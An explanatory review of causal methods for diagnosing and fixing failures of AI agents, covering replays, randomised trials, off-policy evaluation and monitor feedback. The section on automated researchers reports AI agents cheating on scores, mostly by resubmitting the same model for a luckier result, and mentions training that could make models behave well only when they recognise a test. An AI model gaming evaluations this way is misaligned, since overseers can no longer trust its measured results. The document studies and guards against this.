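| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (school maths) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

The edits that failed were also informative. In one inconclusive case, the edit was an instruction for the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three previously inconclusive cases.

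Reading the record without replaying it is a much weaker method. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 failed runs in which earlier researchers had marked the decisive error, and found the label uncertain in 14. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), two people who read the same 30 failed runs gave the same answer for only 15. Judges built on GPT-6 flagged a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, so whatever they flagged had not prevented success.

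*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests every step of a single agent's run. For each step, a language model writes three small corrections, and the step counts as responsible for the failure if any of them makes the run succeed. The system repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), with rates from 21.9% on hard web questions to 52.4% on school maths.

However, 354 of those 555 repairs rest on a prediction. Only for programming tasks did the software execute the corrected run. For the rest, a model predicted whether the correction would have led to success, which means that a forecast stood in for the experiment. On the programming tasks, CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of failures, while a simpler method that has the model criticise and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80.3%. CausalFlow did make smaller edits. (The published counts for its programming tasks are also inconsistent,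 with 523 passes and 488 failures out of a stated total of 947.)

### Why a successful replay proves little

Agents often get different results from the same starting point. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two runs of the same coding model on 980 tasks at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. The outcome changed on 113 tasks (11.5%). In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), an agent won all six comparisons with a reference agent in one run. In the next run, with the same instructions, it lost all six because it got stuck in a loop.

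How much results vary between attempts at the same task depends on the model. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which gives agents three attempts at each of 85 scientific coding tasks, Gemini had mixed results on 33 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on eight.

Researchers who replay only failed runs are bound to include some that failed by bad luck. Suppose an unchanged replay would succeed 25% of the time. The chance that at least two of three succeed is then

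3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 16%

so DoVer would validate about 16% of hypotheses even if none of its edits had any effect. That is close to the share it validated on AssistantBench and the mixed GAIA tasks.

Those replays succeeded 17.6% of the time. If every replay had that same chance, DoVer would have validated only about 8% of the hypotheses, so uniform luck does not fit the data. The successes were clustered, perhaps because some edits worked well, or perhaps because the agents usually solve some of these tasks and happened to fail them the first time. Replays without the edits would distinguish the two explanations, but DoVer's main results do not include any.

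A lucky success is more likely to be counted as a repair in CausalFlow, because any correction at any step can count. If each correction had an independent 10% chance of success whatever it changed, a run with five steps would offer 15 chances, three per step, and the probability of at least one apparent repair would be 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%.

### Replays with controls

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) propose a standard for claims that an agent failed because of something earlier in its run. Researchers should save the system partway through, change only the part of the history they blame, and let the same agent continue. They should also continue from the saved point with the history unchanged, and repeat both versions unless they can show that replay is exact. If 28% of edited replays succeed and 20% of unchanged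 ones do, the edit raises the success rate by 8 percentage points, and most of the rescued runs needed only another try. Dubey's plain retries were a control of this kind.

The proposal also requires researchers to measure whether the saved system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show why this matters. They tested 24 saved states of an environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed script in place of the agent so that any difference had to come from the environment. Five restored copies of each state always behaved the same way as one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Saving that position too removed every difference.

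These differences never changed the final result, because the script kept retrying until it succeeded. Nobody has measured how much they would matter with a real agent. Exact replay may also be impossible with models that run on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one such model, and none of the four pairs of outputs they could compare matched. When exact replay is impossible, researchers have to compare success rates over many replays. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that regenerates a step repeatedly and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, though its published tests use only artificial examples.

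Editing an agent's history doesn't undo what the agent did. If it deleted a file, removing the deletion from the history will not bring the file back. To find out what would have happened without the deletion, researchers have to restart the run from a point before it.

Controlled edits can also help people choose between fixes. Suppose agents do worse late in a long run. If their own earlier mistakes are misleading them, correcting the history should help. If they trust a wrong claim because it is labelled as their own, changing the label should help. If the history is too long, neither fix would do much. Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed a separate comparison for each possibility but have not run the experiment.

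### When the later steps change

An edit also affects what the agent does next. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) studied agents that answer a question through a series of searches. They planted a fault in the results of one search and let the agent continue. In one set of experiments, the fault was one altered fact in a relevant document.

The agents still answered correctly 71% of the time after a fault in the first search and 70% after one in the second, sometimes because a later search could find the correct fact again. They answered correctly 27% of the time after a fault in the third search, but this comes from only 48 cases on one set of questions, so the drop does not reliably measure the effect of a later fault.

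When an answer was wrong, the researchers tried to locate the fault by repairing one search at a time, starting with the earliest, until the answer was right. They either kept the later searches unchanged or let the agent redo them.

| Planted fault | Failed runs | Fault located, later searches kept | Fault located, later searches redone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First search | 91 | 88% | 92% |
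| Second search | 51 | 59% | 14% |

In one example, the agent had to name the president of a country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Indonesia. The researchers changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in the results of the second search, and the agent reported that it could not find the president's name. The test correctly traced the failure to the second search when the later searches were kept, but when they were redone, it traced the failure to the first search, even though that search had correctly identified Indonesia.

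Redoing the later searches probably makes the test misleading, because it also replaces the faulty result with a fresh one. A successful replay from an early step therefore shows that the agent can succeed from there, but it doesn't show that the edited step was wrong. If the later searches are kept instead, and they already build on an early error, repairing the early search may not change the answer.

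Someone choosing a fix will usually want the agent to redo the later steps, as it would in real use. The unchanged replay is then essential, and Pothuru and colleagues have not yet run theirs. Their tests also used the correct answer to recognise a successful repair, so an operator could not run them on a new question.

### Trials on the whole system

In a replay, the model that makes the edits has information that the run failed. A developer needs a change that works without this information, such as a new instruction or tool, and the change will also affect runs that would have succeeded. In *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe FlowFixer, which repairs an agent's workflow instead of a single run. Its repair success rate was 71.3% on failures from three development platforms. The researchers warn that a seemingly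 correct change to one part of a workflow can have side effects in another.

A randomised trial measures the total effect of a fix. Software randomly assigns each incoming case to the old version or the new one. The assignment doesn't depend on how hard the case is, so both groups have the same mix of cases on average. In the earlier example of the checking step, a trial would show that checking reduces failures, although the operators' records suggested the opposite.

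The effects of some changes carry over from one case to the next. If an agent remembers a user's earlier conversations, for example, all of that user's conversations should get the same version. The trial then needs more cases, because conversations with the same user tend to resemble each other. With m conversations per user and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the required number of conversations is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is 2.8 for 10 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2.

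Before release, developers can usually run both versions on the same tasks, so that differences in task difficulty don't affect the comparison. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It solved 77 every time and never solved 28. The overall success rate was 68%, so the variance of a single outcome was 0.68 × 0.32, or 0.22. Run-to-run variation on the other 45 tasks accounts for at most 0.07 of this. Compared with a trial that gives each version a separate group of tasks, a paired trial on all 150 would therefore need about a third as many runs, or fewer, to detect a small improvement.

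A trial should count all failures, not only the kind the fix is meant to prevent. An instruction to ask before deleting files might stop harmful deletions but also make an agent abandon routine work. Developers should decide beforehand which harms to measure and how large an increase they would accept. The trial then has to rule out a larger increase. Finding no statistically significant increase is not enough, because a small trial will miss most real increases.

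A staged release limits the damage from a bad fix. Developers first use the new version on a small random share of real cases, then on larger shares if nothing goes wrong. An early stage without incidents is only weak evidence of safety. If n cases produce no serious failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 1,000 cases without one rule out only rates above 0.3%. Repeated checking also raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal stages gives a 14% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference between two identical versions, so developers need a stricter threshold at each stage.

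### How many cases a trial needs

Researchers often plan a trial to have 80% power at the 5% significance level. This means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it is real, and a 5% chance of reporting an effect if there is none. If the failure rate is p₁ with the old version and p₂ with the new one, each group (or "arm") needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

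The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. To detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, each arm needs 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 cases.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Cases per arm | Expected failures, old version | Expected failures, new version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32% | 16% | 110 | 35 | 18 |
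| 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 46 | 23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 | 47 | 24 |

The number of failures hardly changes between the last two rows. To detect that a fix has halved the rate of any rare failure, a trial must run until the old version has failed nearly 50 times. So a 50-task pilot can detect only very large effects, and trials can rarely directly measure the effect of fixes for the rarest and most serious failures.

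Replay experiments have the same problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp planned to use 288 saved states, with three replays of each version, and calculated that this would detect only differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points or more.

### Running the trial on high-risk cases

An accurate forecaster can make a trial much smaller by finding cases that are likely to fail. Suppose 2% of cases fail and the forecaster identifies the 5% of cases that contain 80% of the failures. Out of 10,000 cases, 200 fail, and 160 of these are among the 500 high-risk cases. The failure rate in that group is 32%, so detecting a halving of that rate takes only about 110 cases per arm.

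The forecaster doesn't have to know what causes the failures. It only selects the cases, and random assignment within them provides the causal evidence.

The method reduces only the number of cases that developers have to run and grade. They would still have to score about 4,400 incoming cases to find 220 high-risk ones, almost as many as the 4,600 that the ordinary trial needs. The method is therefore most useful when running or grading a case is expensive, or when developers want to expose few people to an untested fix. Very rare failures remain hard to study. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the rate in the high-risk group selected by the same forecaster is 0.16%, and detecting a halving of that rate still takes about 29,000 cases per arm.

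A trial on high-risk cases can also miss damage elsewhere. In the example, halving failures among the 500 high-risk cases prevents 80 failures. If the fix also causes failures in 1% of the 9,500 other cases, it adds 95, so the system gets worse overall even though the trial is a clear success. A rise in the low-risk failure rate from 0.42% to 1.26% would be just enough to cancel the benefit. Detecting that rise takes about 1,800 cases per arm, so a thorough check for harm uses up most of the reduction in sample size gained by testing only high-risk cases.

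Developers can include both groups with fewer cases by sampling high-risk cases more heavily. If a quarter of the cases in the trial are high-risk, and the analysis gives each group its true weight, about 870 cases per arm are enough to detect a fall in the overall rate from 2% to 1%. Developers could also apply the fix only to cases with a high score. The small trial then tests exactly what they plan to do, as long as the forecaster keeps selecting the same kind of case.

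Even within the high-risk group, a fix may work much better on some cases than on others, and the average effect does not show this. For example, if half the failures were harmful file deletions and half were unsolved hard bugs, a fix that prevented every deletion but did nothing for the bugs would halve the failure rate. Detecting a difference in effect between two equally sized subgroups takes about four times as many cases as detecting the average effect, if the difference is as large as that average.

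The cases most likely to fail may be the wrong ones to study. A model that predicts failure would give the highest risk to the 28 tasks that the agent never solved in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, but many of them may be too hard for the agent to solve with any small fix. The researchers instead chose failed runs from 21 tasks with intermediate success rates, where they expected a failure to be informative.

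### Automated researchers that choose fixes by results

Developers can also try many fixes and keep whichever works best, without first finding the cause of the failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did this with AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. (An earlier Anthropic-linked system, which Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe in *A3*, also searches for training fixes automatically.)

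The agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. Separate software then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results. They could not see the test questions or use a stronger model to produce training data.

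The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect score that the training closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

An improvement from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these improvements across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not score well by improving just one. The software also rejected methods that significantly reduced performance on tests of knowledge, maths or instruction-following. This check for harm is fairly lenient because small losses can pass if the measurements are noisy.

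Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In tests with Petri, a tool that tests models through simulated conversations, the chosen methods reduced misbehaviour in almost every comparison. They also still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

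The comparison with human researchers is less informative. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across runs, while methods from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. But each researcher proposed one method and could not revise it, whereas the agents' figure comes from the best of about 150 attempts. According to Anthropic, Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

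Choosing the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates the result, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If 150 methods had no effect and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would seem to improve the model by about 8 points. The researchers found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

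Measuring the winning method again on a test that wasn't used to choose it corrects for selection bias. Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so Petri is the cleanest test.

They also had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the 65% may be too high.

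Choosing fixes this way depends on fast and trustworthy measurements. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is hard for people to check, so automated work could contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Some failures also appear only after an agent has worked for days, so running hundreds of trials is impractical.

For such cases, Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to predict whether an intervention will work, so that researchers can run the most promising experiments first. Unlike a failure forecaster, it would learn from interventions and their measured effects. Nobody has yet shown how accurate it would be, and the chosen interventions would still need testing.

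### From tests to real use

A fix that works in tests may not work in deployment, even if the trial was well designed. One reason is a different mix of cases. Suppose a fix lowers the failure rate by 10 points on file tasks and raises it by 2 points on web tasks. In a test with equal numbers of each, failures fall by 4 points. If 90% of real tasks are web tasks, failures rise:

0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 2 = +0.8 points

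Developers can correct for this by weighting each group according to its share of real use. This works only if they have measured the fix's effect in every important group and nothing else about deployment changes that effect.

A training method could also lower the measured failure rate just by making the model better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Chen and colleagues, in their experiments with larger models, rejected methods that increased test awareness. Simulated deployment reduces the problem by using real conversations.

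Varied tests seem to help too. When the agents optimised a model on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise to others. It is therefore encouraging that their other methods worked on an unseen benchmark, in simulated conversations and on larger models. But Chen and colleagues did not measure any of the fixes in real use, or check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

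A randomised trial during deployment avoids most of these problems because it measures the effect on real cases. Its result can still become outdated as users adapt or developers update the model. Where it is safe, developers can keep a small random share of cases on the old version after release to notice if the fix stops working.

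## Can past records of failures show what a fix would do?

Past records can show what a fix would do if they include everything that influenced which cases got the fix, and if each kind of case includes some that got it and some that did not. An operator with months of suitable logs may not need a new experiment. Logs from language models and agents often don't meet these conditions, and few researchers have tried to use them to estimate what a fix would do.

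### Reweighting the records

In the checking-step example, the operators checked 20% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones, so hard tasks are overrepresented among the checked tasks. The adjustment formula from earlier corrects for this by weighting each kind of task by its share of all tasks.

Inverse-probability weighting reaches the same answer by counting some runs more than others. Each checked run gets a weight of one divided by the chance that the operators would check a task of its kind. The 100 checked easy tasks get a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, so they stand for all 500 easy tasks. The 400 checked hard tasks get a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and stand for all 500 hard ones. Five of the checked easy tasks failed and 160 of the checked hard ones did, so the estimated failure rate with checking on everywhere is

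(5/0.2 + 160/0.8) / 1000 = 22.5%

The same calculation for the unchecked tasks gives (40/0.8 + 50/0.2) / 1000, or 30%. Both rates are correct, and neither requires a new run.

Adjustment needs the failure rate for each kind of task, while weighting needs the operators' chance of checking it. With two kinds of task, both are simple counts. When each task is a page of text, both need a statistical model, which may be wrong. A doubly robust estimator uses both models and gives the right answer on average if either one is right. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, use one to train a router from logs in which only one model had answered each query. For a case x and an option t, the estimate is

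r(x, t) + [Y − r(x, t)] / p(t | x)

where r is the predicted outcome, Y is the recorded outcome and p is the estimated chance of choosing t. The second term counts only if the recorded run used option t.

Suppose the outcome model predicts that 30% of checked hard tasks fail, when the true figure is 40%. The 400 checked hard runs fail 10 points more often than predicted. Dividing each run's error by 0.8 and averaging over all 500 hard tasks adds back the missing 10 points. If the predictions had been right, the errors would have averaged zero, and a wrong value of p would not have biased the estimate. Tsiourvas and colleagues report that their router beat existing methods on two public benchmarks, and that ignoring how the old system had chosen models made routing substantially worse.

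### What the records must contain

All of these methods assume that the records include every confounder. They also assume overlap, meaning that every option had some chance of use in every kind of case. If the operators had checked all the hard tasks, nothing in the logs would show how unchecked hard tasks turn out. If they had left only five hard tasks unchecked, each of the five would stand for 100 tasks, and a single extra failure among them would raise the estimated overall rate by 10 points. (A further assumption is that using the fix in one case doesn't affect the others.)

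AI developers have an advantage over doctors here, because software often makes the choice. If a router picks a model using only inputs that it also logs, the developers have a record of every confounder. But if the router always makes the same choice for the same input, there is no overlap. Developers can solve this by having the router sometimes choose at random and log the probability of each choice, which gives later analysts the exact weights.

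Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. Hernán and colleagues give the example of smoking in pregnancy, which lowers babies' birthweight and raises infant mortality. Among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked are less likely to die, because when nonsmokers' babies are small, the cause is often more dangerous. Someone who adjusts for birthweight could conclude that smoking protects these babies.

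The length of an agent's run can mislead in the same way. Checking makes a run longer, and so does getting into trouble. A long run without checking is therefore more likely to be in trouble than an equally long run with it, so comparing only runs of equal length would make checking look better than it is. An estimate of checking's effect should leave out run length, even though it may be an excellent input for forecasting failure. An algorithm that selects variables by how well they predict failure would include it.

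### When nobody recorded difficulty

If the logs don't include difficulty, an analyst sees only that 33% of checked tasks and 18% of unchecked tasks failed, a difference of +15 percentage points. Without further assumptions, the analyst can conclude only that checking every task would produce at least the 165 failures already seen among the checked tasks, and at most 665. Checking none would produce between 90 and 590. The effect of checking could therefore be anything from −42.5 to +57.5 points.

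A sensitivity analysis narrows this range by asking how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Let g be how much more often hard tasks fail than easy ones, and let s be how much more common hard tasks are among checked tasks than among unchecked ones. If g is the same with and without checking, then

true effect = 15 points − g × s

| Hard tasks fail more often by | s = 20 points | s = 40 points | s = 60 points |
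| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | +11 | +7 | +3 |
| 30 points | +9 | +3 | −3 |
| 40 points | +7 | −1 | −9 |

In the example, s is 60 points, and g is 40 points without checking and 35 with it, so the true effect of −7.5 is close to the bottom right cell. The logs can't show which cell is correct, but someone who knows the operators may be confident of upper limits on g and s. If g is at most 40 points, s is at most 60, and the operators did not favour easy tasks, the effect lies between −9 and +15. That range includes zero, so the analyst should not turn checking off based on the logs.

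A developer could also measure difficulty by having other models attempt the logged tasks. Other models' failure rates predicted failure well in Shi and Assunção's study of coding agents. But this measure is noisy, so adjusting for it removes only part of the confounding, and a sensitivity analysis would still be useful.

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) say in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that causal methods are underrepresented in work on language models, even though developers rely heavily on logs. They consider adapting sensitivity analysis to the evaluation of these models largely an open problem. It is also unclear whether a prompt and its logged context contain enough information to remove the confounding in routing.

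### Testing a new policy on old logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from records made under an old one. A policy here is a rule, possibly with some randomness, for choosing an action in each situation. Each record gets the weight

P(action | situation, new policy) / P(action | situation, old policy)

so actions that the new policy would take more often count for more. Inverse-probability weighting is the special case where the new policy always takes the same action.

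The method is most promising when there are only a few possible actions. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) applied it to 280 rated replies from an LLM health coach that chose whether to use a tool and how much detail to give. They estimate a combined score of 0.304 for always using a tool (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524) and 0.044 for never using one (−0.045 to 0.198). But users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities seemed to do worse with tools.

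These results are very tentative. The pilot had seven users in four groups, so differences between groups could easily come from differences between individual users. The overall ranking also depends on how the researchers combined the scores. Never using a tool did better on user satisfaction and an objective score, the two components they report separately.

Weighting works much less well for whole replies. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five versions of a chatbot on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5's ratings as the standard of quality. Even the paper's improved weights put pairs of versions in the right order only 47% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. The order was right 94% of the time on average when each version wrote new replies and a cheaper model, calibrated against a sample of GPT-5's ratings, scored them. But this second method is an experiment,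 since it requires running each version.

The main problem was overlap. Only 19% to 49% of the old version's replies were typical of what a substantially different version would write, and no weighting can supply replies that are missing from the logs. The weights themselves were also unreliable. When Landesberg and Narayan compared the old version with a copy of itself, every weight should have been 1, but the calculated weights varied so much that the data were worth only 26% of their real number. (The two researchers also publish software for the method they recommend.)

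The weight for an agent's whole run is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take half of the logged actions, and 0.5 times as likely to take the other half. The average squared weight is 1.25 per step, so over 50 steps it is 1.25⁵⁰, or about 70,000. About 70,000 logged runs would then provide as much information as one run of the new policy.

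In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested a simpler use of logs, which is to predict what happens if a different model takes over a coding run partway through. She restarted recorded runs 30% and 70% of the way through and let either the same model or a different one continue. After a switch at the 30% point, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one about 75% of the time. When the same model continued, its first action differed in 6% to 35% of runs, depending on the model.

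Gonuguntla then predicted the result of each switch from the new model's own logged run on the same issue. In five cases, either the predicted or the real result was a success, and the prediction was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. There were only five such cases because this was a pilot with two small models that solved at most 3% of the issues in their ordinary runs.

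Other recent proposals avoid these weights. *OTROPE* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need the probability of each reply, which companies often don't disclose. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes training a simulator on logged runs and testing the new policy in it. However, the simulator's prediction of what follows an action that no logged agent took is still a guess.

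### Predicting which cases a fix will help

An uplift model predicts how much an intervention will help in each case. For failures, it estimates

P(failure | no intervention, x) − P(failure | intervention, x)

where x is what is known about the case. If the intervention never turns a success into a failure, this equals ep in the earlier rule for human review. Xiao and colleagues' ALFWorld system contains a model of this kind, trained on runs that they continued both with and without a second look.

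If you train an ordinary forecasting model with the intervention as one of its inputs, then change that input to predict the intervention's effect, the prediction is usually wrong. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, explain that the records may lack a confounder (a factor that influences both the use of the intervention and the outcome), or the model may adjust for something that the intervention affects. They searched about 5,000 health papers and found only 13 with methods for predicting outcomes under hypothetical interventions.

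A few of these papers combine a forecaster with an effect measured in trials. This approach would suit AI developers, who have many records of failures but few experiments. If a fix prevents 20% of failures in a trial, a forecast 50% chance of failure becomes 40% with the fix, and a 5% chance becomes 4%. The calculation assumes that the fix prevents the same share of failures everywhere, which was false for the hard bugs and file deletions in the earlier example.

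The forecaster must also predict the risk without the fix. Lin and colleagues warn that when patients start treatment partway through a study, the untreated risk looks lower than it is. Similarly, if people stepped in to prevent failures in some of the logged runs, a forecaster trained on the logs will underestimate how often the agent fails without help.

Developers can check an uplift model by sorting new cases into groups by predicted benefit, assigning the intervention at random, and comparing failure rates with and without it in each group. They can't check the model case by case, because each case has only one recorded outcome, either with the intervention or without it.

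### Version changes and other natural experiments

Sometimes an outside event or a fixed rule determines which cases get an intervention, for reasons that have little to do with their risk. Researchers call this a natural experiment. An update that reaches every user on the same day looks like one, since nobody chose which tasks to run before or after it, but other things may change at the same time. Liu, Raji and colleagues give the example of New Jersey, where courts began to use algorithmic risk assessments for defendants awaiting trial and the number held in jail fell by 67%. The effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of wider reforms to prosecution.

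Records from a comparison group that did not get an update can help show what the update did. Suppose an update reaches an agent's app but not its API. The failure rate falls from 20% to 16% in the app, and from 20% to 18% in the API. If the app's rate would also have fallen by 2 points without the update, the update caused only 2 points of the app's 4-point drop. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the wrong answer if something else affected the two groups differently, such as an advertising campaign that brought new users to the app.

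Records from a system with an alarm threshold can also show the effect of a fix. If software sends every case with a risk score above 0.60 to a reviewer, cases that score 0.59 and 0.61 should be nearly identical except for the review. A sudden change in the failure rate at 0.60 then measures the effect of review, but only for cases near the threshold. For a new alarm system, those may be the cases where the operator is unsure whether to intervene.

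### Looking for relationships that stay the same

Records from several settings can help separate causes from mere predictors. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, search for models that predict equally well in every setting. They do this because a causal model's predictions generally keep working when somebody intervenes on its inputs, while a non-causal model's predictions can fail badly.

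Suppose a second team of operators has the same mix of tasks but checks 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones.

| Failure rate | First team, checking off | First team, checking on | Second team, checking off | Second team, checking on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks | 18% | 33% | 42% | 12% |
| Easy tasks | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Hard tasks | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |

A forecaster that uses only checking works for the first team but fails for the second. One that uses only difficulty also gives different predictions for the two teams, because hard tasks fail 42% of the time for the first team and 48% for the second. Only a forecaster that uses both gives the same predictions for both teams, and it also gives the correct effect of checking.

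The comparison is useful only because the teams have different habits. If they had the same habits, even the misleading forecaster based on checking alone would pass. The failure rates in the bottom two rows must also be the same for both teams, so records from before and after a model update may be unsuitable. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) adds that causal conclusions are hard to confirm using the same data that produced them.

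### Is causal inference just another kind of prediction?

*Causal Inference Isn't Special* (Fernández-Loría, 2025) argues that causal inference is prediction for a different target population. An ordinary forecaster learns from cases with known outcomes and predicts the outcomes of other cases. To estimate the effect of a fix, researchers learn from cases that got the fix and predict how the remaining cases would have turned out with it.

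In the checking-step example, 33% is a good prediction for the kinds of task that the operators choose to check. Of the 500 tasks they left unchecked, 80% are easy, so the right prediction for those tasks with checking on is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

In fact, 18% of them failed without checking, so checking them would have prevented a third of their failures.

If Fernández-Loría is right, developers can estimate effects with familiar forecasting methods, such as reweighting the training data to resemble the target population. They would still need the assumptions about confounders and overlap. He says ordinary forecasts also depend on assumptions, such as that next year's customers will behave like this year's, but the people who use them often leave these assumptions unstated.

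Operators can compare a forecast for next month with next month's failures, but no later record will show what would have happened if they had checked a task that they left unchecked. Hernán and colleagues conclude that no measure computed from such records can establish the accuracy of a causal estimate. So a forecaster can score perfectly on held-out checked tasks and still be badly wrong about how the unchecked ones would have gone with checking. AI developers can often find out by rerunning those tasks with checking on.

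### What a sufficiently robust forecaster must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions after a large enough range of changes to that environment. The proof shows how an observer could extract the model from the agent's decisions.

In a simplified version, a forecaster bets on whether a task will fail. A correct bet on failure pays $4 and a correct bet on success pays $1, so the forecaster should bet on failure whenever the chance of failure is above 20%. An observer tells the forecaster that checking will be on for every task and that a random share m of the results will be overwritten with successes. The failure rate is then (1 − m) × 22.5%, which falls to 20% when m is 1/9. With checking off for every task, the rate is (1 − m) × 30%, which falls to 20%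 when m is 1/3.

The observer doesn't need to know either failure rate in advance. If the forecaster switches its bet at 1/9 with checking and 1/3 without, the observer can calculate failure rates of 22.5% and 30%, respectively, and conclude that checking prevents failures. A forecaster that had learned only the association in the logs, where the failure rate was 33% with checking and 18% without, would switch at the wrong point with checking. Without checking, it would never bet on failure, so it would lose money.

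The theorem covers almost all environments of the type that Richens and Everitt study. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, by an amount roughly proportional to the shortfall. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after these changes.

A failure forecaster with this kind of robustness would therefore contain the information needed to choose a fix. But high accuracy on ordinary data is not evidence that a forecaster is robust in this way. The theorem assumes that the agent performs well under interventions on every variable that affects its utility. To check this directly, developers would have to make those interventions and observe the results, which would itself give them much of the experimental evidence they wanted.

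The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as betting on a run's outcome. It doesn't cover stopping the run or correcting the agent, but Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to decisions like these. They also expect that agents robust to fewer changes have some causal knowledge, though less.

### When a forecast changes the records

Once people act on a forecast, the new records no longer show how cases would have turned out if no one had acted. Suppose a critic raises 100 alarms and 80 of those runs would have failed. Operators prevent 60 of the failures, so the log shows 20 failures and 80 apparent false alarms. If developers retrain the critic on this log without recording the operators' responses, it will learn that such runs are fairly safe. It may then stop raising alarms for them, and the failures will return.

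If the log labels every run that a monitor stops as a failure, every alarm appears correct. In Wang and colleagues' study of early stopping, about a quarter of the runs that the monitor stopped with Qwen3.6-27B would have succeeded. Retraining the monitor on those labels would teach it to repeat these false alarms.

Withdrawing useful help can raise a forecaster's AUROC, just as adding a harmful checking step would in the earlier example. Suppose an operator gives human help on 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and 10 of the easy tasks and 50 of the hard ones fail. The operator then withdraws help from the hard tasks because a forecaster predicts they are likely to fail anyway. Without help, 80 of the hard tasks fail. Total failures rise from 60 to 90, and the AUROC of a forecaster that gives every hard task the same higher risk score than every easy one rises from 0.74 to 0.85.

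Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in a setting with two groups. The meaning depends on who got help before and who gets it now.

| Who got help before | Who gets help now | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | High-risk cases | The policy did harm | The policy helped |
| Everybody | High-risk cases | The policy helped | The policy did harm |
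| Nobody | Low-risk cases | The policy helped | The policy did harm |
| Everybody | Low-risk cases | The policy did harm | The policy helped |

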